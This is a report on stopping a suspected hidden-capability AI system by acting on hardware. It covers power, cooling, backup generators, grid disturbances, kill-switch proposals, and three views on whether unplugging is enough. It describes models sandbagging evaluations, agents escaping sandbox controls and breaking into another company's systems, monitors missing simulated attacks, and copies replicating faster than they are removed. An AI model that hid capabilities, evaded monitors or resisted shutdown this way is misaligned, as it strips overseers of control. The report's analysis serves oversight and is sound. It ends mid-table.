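# Controlling a suspected intelligent computer by physically disabling its hardware

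## Ways of physically stopping a computer

Physical shutdown means stopping a computer by acting on its hardware, power supply or cables rather than by giving its software an instruction. People usually propose it as a last resort against an artificial intelligence (AI) system that they no longer trust. This report covers the case in which operators suspect that a computer is more capable than it shows, perhaps because its test scores are oddly uneven or because it fails at a task that it managed the week before.

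Someone can suspect that a computer is intelligent without believing it is conscious. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" for machines whose behaviour would seem to require intelligence if a human showed it, and that definition is enough here. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can do harm without being conscious or hostile. The suspicion is also plausible. Perez cites research from 2024 showing that language models, the AI systems that produce text, can strategically underperform on evaluations. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large AI companies to report any case outside testing in which a system conceals a capability from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

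Cutting a computer's power can serve two purposes, and people who propose it often do not say which they have in mind. Operators may want to control the machine by stopping it, whatever it turns out to be. They may also want to find out what it can do or what it is aiming at, and hope to learn this from its reaction or the state of its parts.

Control succeeds if the activity stops and does not start again, even if nobody ever understands the machine. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which covers situations where human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system, sets a lower standard for containment, under which the system may survive provided that it cannot operate freely. Checking succeeds only if the operators learn something new. An action can therefore do well at one and badly at the other. Burning the machine, for example, controls that machine fairly well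 but leaves nothing to examine.

### What a running system needs

Each physical intervention works by taking away some of the equipment an AI system runs on. This equipment needs electricity, which a data centre (a building that houses many computers) normally draws from the grid, with batteries and generators as backup. The processors, the chips that do the arithmetic, turn almost all of this electricity into heat, so the building also needs cooling. Chips that overheat slow down or switch off.

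Cooling gets less attention than power, but losing it can be as disruptive. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre complex in Aurora, Illinois, halted the futures and options markets of the exchange operator CME Group (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The markets stayed down for more than ten hours (Insurance Journal, *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage*, 2025).

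A computer also has two kinds of memory. Working memory holds whatever the processors are using at the moment, such as the text of a conversation and the half-finished calculations for the next reply. It loses its contents when the power goes off, usually within seconds. Storage (hard disks, solid-state drives, tape) keeps its contents without power, typically for years. A power cut can therefore erase an unsaved document but leave last week's saved version intact.

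Finally, network links connect the system to its users and to the outside services it works with. Other links connect the machines to each other, because a large model often does not fit on one chip and its calculations have to pass between several.

One person can do all of this to a single machine in a single room. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research organisation RAND, says in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping a system at the level of a building or data centre "could be trivially easy". A kill switch is any physical or software mechanism prepared in advance to stop an AI system quickly. Perez's simplest example of a stop is the red button beside an escalator, where the hazard is plain to see and anyone present may press the button.

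The most powerful commercial AI systems run in corporate data centres, usually in several at once. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that turning off a phone does nothing to the systems people use on it, because they run elsewhere. The Indian Express (2026) contrasts the kill switch on a factory floor, which halts one machine, with AI infrastructure that companies spread over many sites and equip with backup systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a company can turn off individual servers but has no single plug to pull.

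During the CME outage, the exchange's recovery plan allowed it to move to a data centre in the New York area. CME chose not to move because it expected a brief outage, so a fault in one building halted trading. If it had moved, the fault might have interrupted trading only for as long as the switch took. Similarly, disabling one building might stop a service only until it switches to a second site.

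An operator that knows where all its machines are can, at least in principle, unplug each one, even if there are many. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown technically relatively straightforward as long as the systems stay inside data centres. In its more pessimistic scenario, many copies are running on consumer hardware, and the authorities would first have to work out which machines to switch off.

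### Weights, training, serving and agents

A copy of an AI model is separate from the computer it runs on. Model weights are the stored numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps, over an enormous number of examples, until the model's outputs are close to what its developers want. For the largest models, this takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Serving, also called inference, means running the trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. It needs far less computing power than training, and ordinary serving does not change the weights.

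A model's weights are stored as ordinary files. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with access to the files can copy them, and a company that serves a model from ten data centres normally keeps at least one copy in each. Stopping one machine therefore stops only one instance of the model, which can be run again as long as a readable copy of the weights and suitable chips exist somewhere.

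An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. Thinh Nguyen, a University of Florida law professor also quoted in the Arizona Daily Star article, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding program that passes instructions to the model and carries out what the model returns. Operators may need to stop the harness as well as the model, and the two can run on different machines. If the connection to one company's model fails, Nguyen says, the harness can switch to another company's model and carry on.

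Nguyen says that a language model without a harness has no personality and so cannot be rogue. That seems too strong, because the weights determine how a model responds to whatever a harness feeds it, and a different model in the same harness may well behave differently. But he is right that an operator who stops only the model may leave the rest of the agent running.

Stopping an agent also does not undo the actions it has already taken. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to check whether it is still pending. The same article reports August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which says that emergency controls may have to cut agents' links to the infrastructure running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes.

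### Five interventions compared

The table below lists five interventions, from the mildest to the most destructive. Pausing the program is not a physical shutdown, but it is included for comparison. Each intervention applies to one machine or one site, and none affects copies of the model elsewhere.

| Intervention | What stops | What survives | Can operators undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the program | The model's calculations and, for an agent, its next steps | Working memory, storage and the weights; any instruction that has already gone out | Yes, and the run can continue from the same point |
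| Disconnect the network | Contact with users, outside tools and other sites | Working memory, storage and the weights; calculations that need no outside link can go on | Yes, by reconnecting, though some tasks may have failed in the meantime |
| Cut the power, including backup power | All computing on the machine | Storage, including the weights; working memory goes blank | Largely: the model restarts from storage, but unsaved work does not come back |
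| Damage a part | Whatever depends on that part, which may be the whole machine | The other parts, often including storage; working memory only if the power stays on | Only by repair or replacement |
| Destroy the machine and its storage | Everything on the machine | Nothing on the machine | No, unless a copy of the weights exists elsewhere |

The first row covers several related measures. Axios reports that MuleSoft, owned by the software firm Salesforce, sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire customer account. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to maintain separate capabilities for stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the technology down. "Switch it off" could mean any of these, and only some of them stop the model from computing.

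Disconnection is the method most easily mistaken for a shutdown. A disconnected machine looks dead from the outside because nothing comes out of it, but its processors may be as busy as before. DIGIT reports that the NCSC's guidance grades network restrictions on four levels. On the strictest level, the agent has no external network access but can keep working because it uses a model that runs locally.

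*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes cutting all power to a data centre, both primary and backup, from unplugging particular chips or servers while the rest of the building keeps running. Cutting all power also stops any important non-AI computing there, so the paper advises against housing AI and such computing in the same building. Outsiders can confirm either kind of power cut, which they cannot do with a software pause. An inspector can monitor the building's power draw or point a camera at the unplugged servers, without trusting anything the machine reports about itself.

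Damage is harder to contain. In March 2026 drone strikes hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it too. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes the company as describing structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that the fire department shut off power to one facility and its generators. Even so, the company reported "degraded availability" for a range of services across the two regions, not a complete outage, and estimated that fully restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day. These were wartime attacks on general cloud infrastructure, not attempts to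 stop an AI system, but they suggest that the extent of physical damage is a poor guide to what stops running.

Destroying hardware permanently destroys the data on it only if no copies exist elsewhere. A 2025 fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service, which runs government computer systems, disabled 647 systems and directly damaged 96 of them. One of the 96 was G-Drive, which stored working files for 125,000 officials and had no backup. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that the government declared about 858 terabytes of data unrecoverable. An official said that final reports and similar papers had probably survived because a separate document system also held them. An AI model could be lost in the same way if its weights existed in only one building, but a company that has spent heavily on training has a strong reason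 to keep copies elsewhere.

### What a restart brings back

Suppose the operators from the opening case serve the 200-gigabyte model mentioned above, which does good work on ordinary programming tasks but gives weak answers whenever a question looks like part of a test. If they cut the power, they erase the working memory, including the conversations in progress, any evidence those contained, and the copy of the weights that the processors were using, but the weights on the drive remain intact.

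On Tuesday the operators turn the power back on, and the machine loads the same 200 gigabytes into working memory. They can verify this with a checksum, a short code computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. Monday's checksum and Tuesday's match. The operators then enter an examination question, and the machine gives a weak answer again.

A language model's output depends on its weights, its input (including the conversation so far), and, for most models, random choices made when picking words. A power cut erases the old input, but the weights and the software that runs the model are reloaded from storage. Given the same input, the restarted model therefore has the same probability of giving each possible answer as before. A particular reply may differ because the random choices differ, but two replies a minute apart could also differ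 without a power cut.

There are two minor exceptions. An agent may have saved notes to storage, in which case part of its old *x* returns as well. A model stopped during training goes back to the last saved version of its weights and loses whatever it learned after that. Neither exception gives the operators a model with new dispositions, which would require changing *W* by training the model further or loading a different set of weights. The AI Kill Switch Act allows for loading different weights, since its graduated measures include moving operations to a backup system or to an earlier version of the technology. The bill would also require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model weights, so the suspect model would remain in storage, where investigators could examine it or someone could start it again.

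## Three views on whether pulling the plug is enough

Being able to switch a machine off may not be enough to control an AI system, because a restart brings back the same model. People disagree about how much that matters. Some think pulling the plug is enough, since no computer can do anything without power. Others expect that a capable system would not stay easy to unplug. A third group thinks a shutdown can work only if people have prepared for it. Hardly anyone has argued fully for any of these views, and most of the arguments are scattered across interviews, letters and online posts.

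### The plug is enough

The idea of pulling the plug is almost as old as the electronic computer. In May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, about machines that might come to think better than people. He allowed that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* presents the remark as a joke with some common sense in it.

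Turing gives this view little support, though. His sentence begins with "even if", so he grants only for the sake of argument that switching off the power would work. His main point is that people would feel humbled whether or not it did. In another talk from about the same year, he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

President Donald Trump seems to think that pulling the plug is enough. When a television interviewer asked him whether AI might one day turn on humanity, he answered that people "always have something to stop them", according to Axios, and imagined "a little gear" for dealing with a robot he disliked. Standart's *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект* reports that the British channel GB News broadcast the interview on 3 September 2026. Trump added that people make these machines and that making them will always start with people. He did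 not explain what the gear would be. Eleven days after the broadcast, he wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. That power applies to the machines' owners, so it is useful only if the owners can stop the machines.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, assumes that AI companies can stop their own systems. According to the headline of Äripäev's *Nvidia juht AI-laboritele* (2026), he advises AI laboratories to close if they cannot contain their models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told laboratory heads who wanted a slowdown to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Neither man was talking about physically disabling hardware, but their advice makes sense only if a company can stop its system when it decides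 to.

A fuller version of the argument would run like this:

1. Every AI system runs on computers, and no computer runs without electricity.
2. People control the electricity supply.
3. The most capable systems need sites that are too big to hide or move.
4. The people who run those sites stop systems that misbehave.
5. So people can stop any AI system that is dangerous enough to need stopping.

Nobody disputes the first premise. Jack Debes (2026), in *Letters to the Editor*, accepts it even though he has a low opinion of kill switches. He expects a smarter AI to defeat any switch that people build, but thinks that depriving AI of electricity and computing power would still slow it down, so he wants an immediate halt to new power plants and data centres. He also appeals to physics, believing that systems that need a constant flow of energy always grow more complex. His remedy doesn't depend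 on this claim, which is doubtful because one of his examples is a hurricane, and hurricanes die out.

The third premise depends on the scale of the equipment. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and permits, so its owner cannot move it quickly. This is true of the sites where companies train their largest models, but less clearly true of the sites where they run those models for users, because a model that only a giant site could train may run at a much smaller one.

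On the fourth premise, The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the BBC that most laboratories have ways of pulling the plug on their systems. OpenAI has rebuilt its emergency procedure since its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that under the new procedure, one AI system monitors the written reasoning of the others and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight, and it also means that a system people could have paused kept running because no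 alarm alerted them.

Gary McGraw, a security researcher who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, blames the Hugging Face incident on a badly engineered sandbox (a closed environment for testing software). He argues that any harm results from how people built and deployed the system. If he is right, the incident is evidence of careless engineering, not of unstoppable machines.

Perhaps the most useful support comes from Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a building-level shutdown trivially easy. He told Peter Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but he called a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". On his view, pulling the plug is enough as long as the problem is confined to a particular place.

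### A capable system would not stay easy to unplug

Officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked an AI researcher whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. The researcher wrote up the answer in *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It describes six properties that can make a system hard to unplug: speed, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansion. Enough of any one of these can make a system hard to unplug.

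The post sets aside the question of whether a machine would want to avoid being switched off, calling it "really a separate question". Most of the six concern a system's relation to the people around it, such as whether they can react in time or manage without it. A system could therefore become hard to unplug even if it had no ill will toward anyone.

Speed matters because a switch is useless if someone reaches it too late. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take 360 actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to identify a false alarm. Faster shutdown mechanisms would help, but the post treats them as a minor palliative and puts more weight on anticipating trouble and building cautiously.

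Early warning can make up for slow reactions. A meteorite is easier to deal with if astronomers spot it years ahead than if they spot it on the day. But people may not notice that a system is becoming powerful, or they may know it is but not notice that it is on course to cause harm, and so have no reason to switch it off.

Testing does not fully solve this. However many questions the operators ask, another program could give all the same answers and behave differently on the next question, so observing a system from outside cannot guarantee how it will behave in general. Researchers would have to understand its inner workings, and according to the post, their methods are not yet good enough to detect a goal or an intention in a system this way. Even fully understanding each system might not be enough, because several systems can interact in ways that none of them shows alone.

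Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, giving it ten chances to catch each one. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them all ten times. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures don't measure how much ordinary misbehaviour would go undetected. But they suggest that an operator with a working switch and a working monitor may still get no alarm.

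The next obstacle, robustness, is mostly a product of good engineering. Software engineers try to avoid any single point of failure, meaning a part whose loss would bring down the whole service, and they plan for somebody pulling out a power supply, by accident or on purpose. Anyone who later wants to stop the service has to find and disable every duplicate part. The post has no clear remedy, which is understandable, since customers pay for reliability and the same precautions keep a hospital's records online.

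People also come to depend on systems. Banks are "too big to fail" when their collapse would ruin others, and an AI system that payments or medical care rely on could become so too. Switching it off would then cause harm, and anyone who stood to lose would have a reason to resist. The post's author asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" would be, and expects some of the earliest resistance to come from people who have grown attached to an AI companion or who worry about its welfare. The author guesses that concern about welfare is misplaced for present systems but admits that nobody knows.

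Defence covers anything that protects a system against being disabled. The post counts public relations and legal protection as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so a company that obtained a court order against a shutdown would also be defending its system. A defence may work without anyone using it, if the threat of it deters people from trying to disable the system.

Of these properties, expansion most often leads to the others. A system that copies itself gains spare parts and a means of repair, and its growth can be too small to notice until it is very fast. Exame's *Por que não dá para simplesmente 'desligar a IA da tomada'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described this worry to CBS News. He imagined an AI with ten thousand cooperating copies, where if people unplug half, the rest keep running and multiplying.

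The share of copies that people must remove depends on how fast the copies spread. If their number grows by a factor *g* each day and people then remove a fraction *r* of them, the number is multiplied daily by *g*(1 − *r*), so it falls only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*. When the copies double each day, removing half of them only keeps the number steady. When they grow tenfold, people have to remove more than nine in ten to reduce the number. This assumes that the copies never run short of suitable computers, which is doubtful for a model that needs expensive chips.

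When the post appeared, its author thought that AI systems could not yet make themselves robust in this way. But in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. NDTV's *"Negative Forces": Trump Slams AI Critics Day After Global Slowdown Call* quotes the passage. Amodei was extrapolating from the Hugging Face incident, which he said hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

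Some of these properties can arise without ill will more easily than others. Developers who compete for customers already have reasons to make their systems fast, robust and hard to do without, but they have less reason to want a system that hides its aims, defends itself or spreads on its own. According to the post, those traits would come mainly from later systems that understand their own situation, though mistakes or malicious people could produce them sooner.

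The argument on the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies more on the machine's motives. Its first premise is that companies are reluctant to turn off what earns them money. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that when companies saw AI systems planning to steal their own weights, they explained each case away by saying that the system was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to count. The second premise is that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time the operators noticed anything, it could be running somewhere else. The conclusion is that, while companies keep doing this, only the systems' limited abilities prevent an escape.

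The companies' explanations may have been correct each time. An incompetent attempt does no damage, and a contrived test can produce behaviour that would not occur elsewhere. But incompetence is no longer reassuring once a more capable model exists, so the same company would need to judge the next case afresh.

Companies may also not always have a financial incentive to keep a system on. Sacks pointed out that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. According to WYSO, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he would delay taking the company public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and that its officials had discussed pausing tests. But Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned", and he doubts that anyone would use even a simple local switch.

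If the second view is right, people have to act before they need to pull the plug. The forum post's main advice is to avoid building systems that people cannot unplug. A company that takes this advice may have to give up some of the speed and reliability its customers want.

### A shutdown works only if people have prepared it

The third view accepts most of these obstacles but holds that planning can reduce several of them. On this view, the operators of a site can usually stop what runs there, but in an emergency they will have little time to work out who may give the order, what else will fail and what should take over. An unplanned shutdown will therefore come too late or risk so much damage that people hesitate to order it, so the planning has to be done beforehand.

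Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks of a kill switch as a set of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. If companies lack the right policies, he told Hall, "they have no prayer". Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, doubts that companies have practised a shutdown. In Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026), he says he knows of no public evidence of AI companies doing anything like a fire drill, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies could shut their leading models down completely, though they may have held drills in private. Clark thinks lawmakers may have to require a means of shutdown.

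Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests preparing for an emergency by designing every data-centre chip to stop unless it receives a keep-alive signal from the authorities each minute. Some trains have a similar device, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. In an emergency, the authorities could stop all the machines by withholding the signal, without having to find and reach each one.

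The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, made a similar proposal in 2024 for chips that run only with a valid operating licence. According to Axios, the think tank accepts that existing versions would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to ensure all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would presumably keep working. A keep-alive signal would also create a new risk, since a fault in it could stop every machine that depended on it, including those doing useful work.

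#### Safe fallback

The safe fallback proposal addresses dependence on AI systems. Regulators would require AI providers to have a plan for taking a dangerous system offline quickly without badly disrupting the work it does, just as they require hospitals to have backup power. Providers would usually hand the work to a weaker but more trustworthy model, or to software that does not use AI.

Imagine a company uses a provider's newest model to watch its network for intruders. The provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are colluding to launch a cyberattack. It notifies its customers and immediately redirects their requests to an older model, reformatting the requests to suit it. The provider also makes its checks for misuse more sensitive, while the company puts human security experts on call to make up for the older model's weaknesses. Once the provider has stopped the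 threat, studied it and fixed the cause, it restores the newer model. Everyone involved agreed on and tested these steps beforehand.

The argument for making this compulsory is that a provider keeps most of the profit from leaving its system on, while others would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so the provider will tend to spend too little on being able to stop it. The idea came partly from an ordinary malfunction, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 began producing nonsense and the company took seven hours to fix it. That delay would be unacceptable for a service that runs something critical.

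It is not obvious what safe fallback should fall back to, as its proposer admits. In the example, the older model has to defend a network against the newer one, and it may not be able to. The plan also assumes that the AI systems run mostly on servers that people control and monitor. It would make a shutdown less disruptive, and so perhaps easier to order, but it would do little about a copy running elsewhere.

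#### Levers in the energy sector

Another proposal, which starts from the first view's third premise, would prepare the electricity supply. Software can be copied and chips can be smuggled, but the operator of a site that draws hundreds of megawatts has to request a power connection. That gives the authorities several opportunities to act before an emergency.

The authorities could require the owner of a large new data centre to declare what will run there, whether it will train or serve advanced models, and who its main customers are. Independent auditors could check the answers. Access to the grid, or to better supply terms, could depend on passing those checks and having a working shutdown procedure. Later the owner would have to report major changes, such as a large increase in backup generation. The authorities would then know before cutting the power whether the building also ran other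 services, such as a hospital's records.

Utilities already impose conditions of this kind, though to protect the grid rather than to guard against dangerous AI. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, has a special tariff for cryptocurrency mining that lets it make these customers cut their demand to 5 per cent of their recent peak, with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with US utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to a gigawatt at critical times.

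Under the Quebec rules, a 300-megawatt AI site would have to cut its power use to 15 megawatts. Training there would largely stop, at least for the 300 hours (twelve and a half days). But a server that can run the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier example draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 15 megawatts could still power more than a thousand of them. The limit, which is meant to protect the grid, would slow an AI developer but might not stop any of its models. An emergency order meant to stop them all would have to cut power to zero and cover the backup generators too.

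Supporters of the proposal want energy controls as one layer among several, and do not claim they would be enough alone. Electricity is easier to get than advanced chips, and a developer could build its own generators, spread the computing over many small sites or move abroad. But supporters argue that a method of evading chip controls may not also work against energy controls.

### Where the views part

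Everyone agrees that a processor stops without electricity, but they disagree about whether people can cut all power to a site that its owners designed to keep running, and whether they can do so without cutting off other users whose services matter. The first view depends on this being possible wherever a dangerous system runs, while the energy proposal requires it only at large sites and after years of preparation.

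Network cables and copies of the model matter as much as the power supply. The three views differ on how many other computers could run a copy, and on whether operators can isolate a system before it sends anything out.

Within the second view, the argument on the book's site depends on the machine's incentives, while the forum post's argument mostly does not. Researchers have used experiments and a mathematical model called the off-switch game to study whether a machine would have an incentive to resist shutdown. The answer affects how much resistance a shutdown plan has to allow for.

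The human decision may be the hardest part to plan. "The problem is, there are people involved," Nitzberg told Hall, and those people might have to decide before they have all the information. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified, even as lawmakers propose bills on them.

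All three views are about control, and their holders say much less about what operators could learn from a shutdown. Operators who suspect a hidden intelligence usually care about that too. A machine that shuts down without resisting when they cut the power might have been harmless, or it might have been waiting for them to turn it back on. Casper's fire drill would test whether the staff and the switches work, but whether it could also tell the operators anything about the machine is a separate question.

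## Whether cutting the electricity stops a data centre

A processor stops without electricity, but a data centre can run for some time without the grid because it has backup power for outages. The backup equipment works the same way whether a storm or a government order caused the outage, so if a utility disconnected the site, the generators would normally start and the computers would stay on. Someone would also have to shut down the backup supply, and the site operator's staff are best placed to do that.

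### How backup power takes over

Most computers crash if their supply fails for more than a small fraction of a second, and a diesel generator takes longer than that to start. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries with a fast electronic switch, covers the gap. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the reliability of the continent's grid, describes the handover. It runs roughly like this:

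1. The grid voltage drops sharply or disappears.
2. The UPS switches the computers to its batteries at once.
3. If the grid voltage recovers within moments, the UPS usually switches them back.
4. If it does not, a generator starts and takes over before the batteries run down.
5. The generator carries the site until the grid supply returns.

Some sites use large UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts, others put a small one in each server rack, and others store energy in a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts. With a flywheel system, staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand, so a disturbance lasting milliseconds can leave the site on diesel for much longer. The cooling equipment also needs backup power.

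People inside a data centre may notice very little when it switches to backup power. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Power Magazine) that the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

The batteries usually last minutes, because they only have to cover brief disturbances or the time a generator needs to start. The generators can run as long as they have fuel and nothing breaks. Gottlieb, citing Virginia's environmental regulator, reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that a substation fire in Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025.

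The fuel lasts longer if the site does less computing. Suppose a 300-megawatt site stores enough diesel for two days at full load. If its operators switch off nine-tenths of the equipment, the same fuel might last nearly three weeks. As under the Quebec rules, a large training run would have to stop, but plenty of power would remain to run trained models. Waiting for the tanks to run dry is therefore a poor way to stop a trained model, unless someone also blocks fuel deliveries.

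### Cutting the supply from outside or inside

The site's operator controls both grid and backup power. Its staff can end the running programs, save whatever investigators may want, turn off the servers and keep the generators from starting. They can also choose which machines to stop. A utility controls only the grid connection, which often serves many customers in the same building, so disconnecting it to target one customer would put all of them on backup power.

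A shutdown from inside can be automatic. Axios reports that OpenAI aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Backup power would not prevent such a procedure from working, because the procedure would stop the computing directly. But it would depend on the company's software working properly while some of that software was misbehaving.

Outsiders also need a way to check that the computers are off. A site that has shut down and a site that has moved to its own generators look the same at the utility's meter, since neither draws power from the grid. To tell them apart, an inspector has to measure the power reaching the servers, or at least find out whether the generators are running.

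### Three disturbances in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Three times since 2024, a fault on a transmission line there has caused dozens of them to disconnect from the grid at once. These events tested the switch to backup power on a larger scale than any operator would try deliberately.

On 10 July 2024 a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line. The line's automatic equipment tried several times to restore the connection, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, all of it at data centres, because their own controls had switched them to backup power. NERC found that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of them.

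Most of the data centres stayed on backup power because their controls count grid disturbances. If a few occur within about a minute, the controls treat the grid as unreliable and keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid this way and did not return for hours. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) counts about 70 data centres. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a NERC presentation, counts about 60 places where data centres drew power, each using between 2 and 85 megawatts. The counts may differ only because they divide up the same sites differently.

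On 17 February 2025, another high-voltage line malfunctioned and about 40 data centres switched to backup power. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., puts the drop in demand at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The third disturbance was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on a line owned by the utility Dominion Energy, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

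These cases show more about the first few minutes without the grid than about the following days, because the faults were brief and the data centres could have gone back to the grid much sooner than many did. The substation fire is better evidence of how long backup can last. The incident reports do not track individual computers, so some may have crashed during the handover. Even so, data centres drawing thousands of megawatts moved off the grid without warning and, according to the reports, ran on backup power rather than shutting down. A utility that disconnected data centres deliberately could expect much the same result.

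### Why a sudden cut endangers the grid

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. If a large amount of demand vanishes, they briefly produce more than customers are using. Their generators speed up, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Power stations disconnect to avoid damage if either moves too far from normal. If enough disconnect, the surplus becomes a shortage and blackouts can spread.

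Reuters' *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) reports that after one of these sudden losses, PJM and Dominion had to reduce power station output to avoid cascading outages. The grid frequency reached 60.047 hertz in July 2024, which NERC did not consider alarming, and 60.092 hertz in July 2026.

One loss of demand can also cause another. In July 2026 about 2,970 megawatts of data centres left first, and their departure pushed up the voltage. Roughly a minute later the high voltage sent another 1,099 megawatts to backup power. (The two figures add up to more than the total of 3,800, perhaps because some of the first group had already come back.)

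A few months before that disturbance, PJM's head of operations told Blunt and Hiller that he worried about the grid losing 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. When it did lose about 3,800, PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in about nine minutes. Wharton's charts indicate that neighbouring grids helped by taking more power, with the flow out to them rising from about 2,100 to 5,300 megawatts in half a minute. Texas has only weak links to other grids, and its operator estimates that losing more than about 2,600 megawatts at once would put the whole system at risk.

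Disconnecting one 300-megawatt site would be a small disturbance by comparison, but disconnecting a whole region's data centres would be a much larger one. Dominion gives the maximum demand of the data centres in its two northern Virginia clusters as about 4,200 and 2,200 megawatts. If both clusters disconnected at maximum demand, the grid would lose roughly 6,400 megawatts of load, far more than in July 2026. At worst, a hurried order could black out homes and hospitals while the data centres kept running on diesel generators.

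The risk would be much the same if data centre operators shut down their sites from inside, since the grid loses the demand either way. They could reduce it by shutting down in stages, with enough warning for power stations to lower their output to match, but this would give a dangerous system more time to act. Grid operators would also need to plan the restart, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning at once would create the opposite imbalance.

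Regulators are trying to stop data centres from disconnecting from the grid so readily. Texas introduced rules in August 2026 that require large sites to stay connected through certain short disturbances, and PJM expects similar national requirements in 2027. These rules should make accidental disconnections rarer. Data centres will still need backup power for longer outages, however, so cutting the grid supply will not by itself shut them down.

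### Six steps before and including a grid cut

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, discusses when US authorities would want to cut the electricity to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, and what could defeat the attempt. It lists the possible responses in escalating order, with the grid cut last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

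| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
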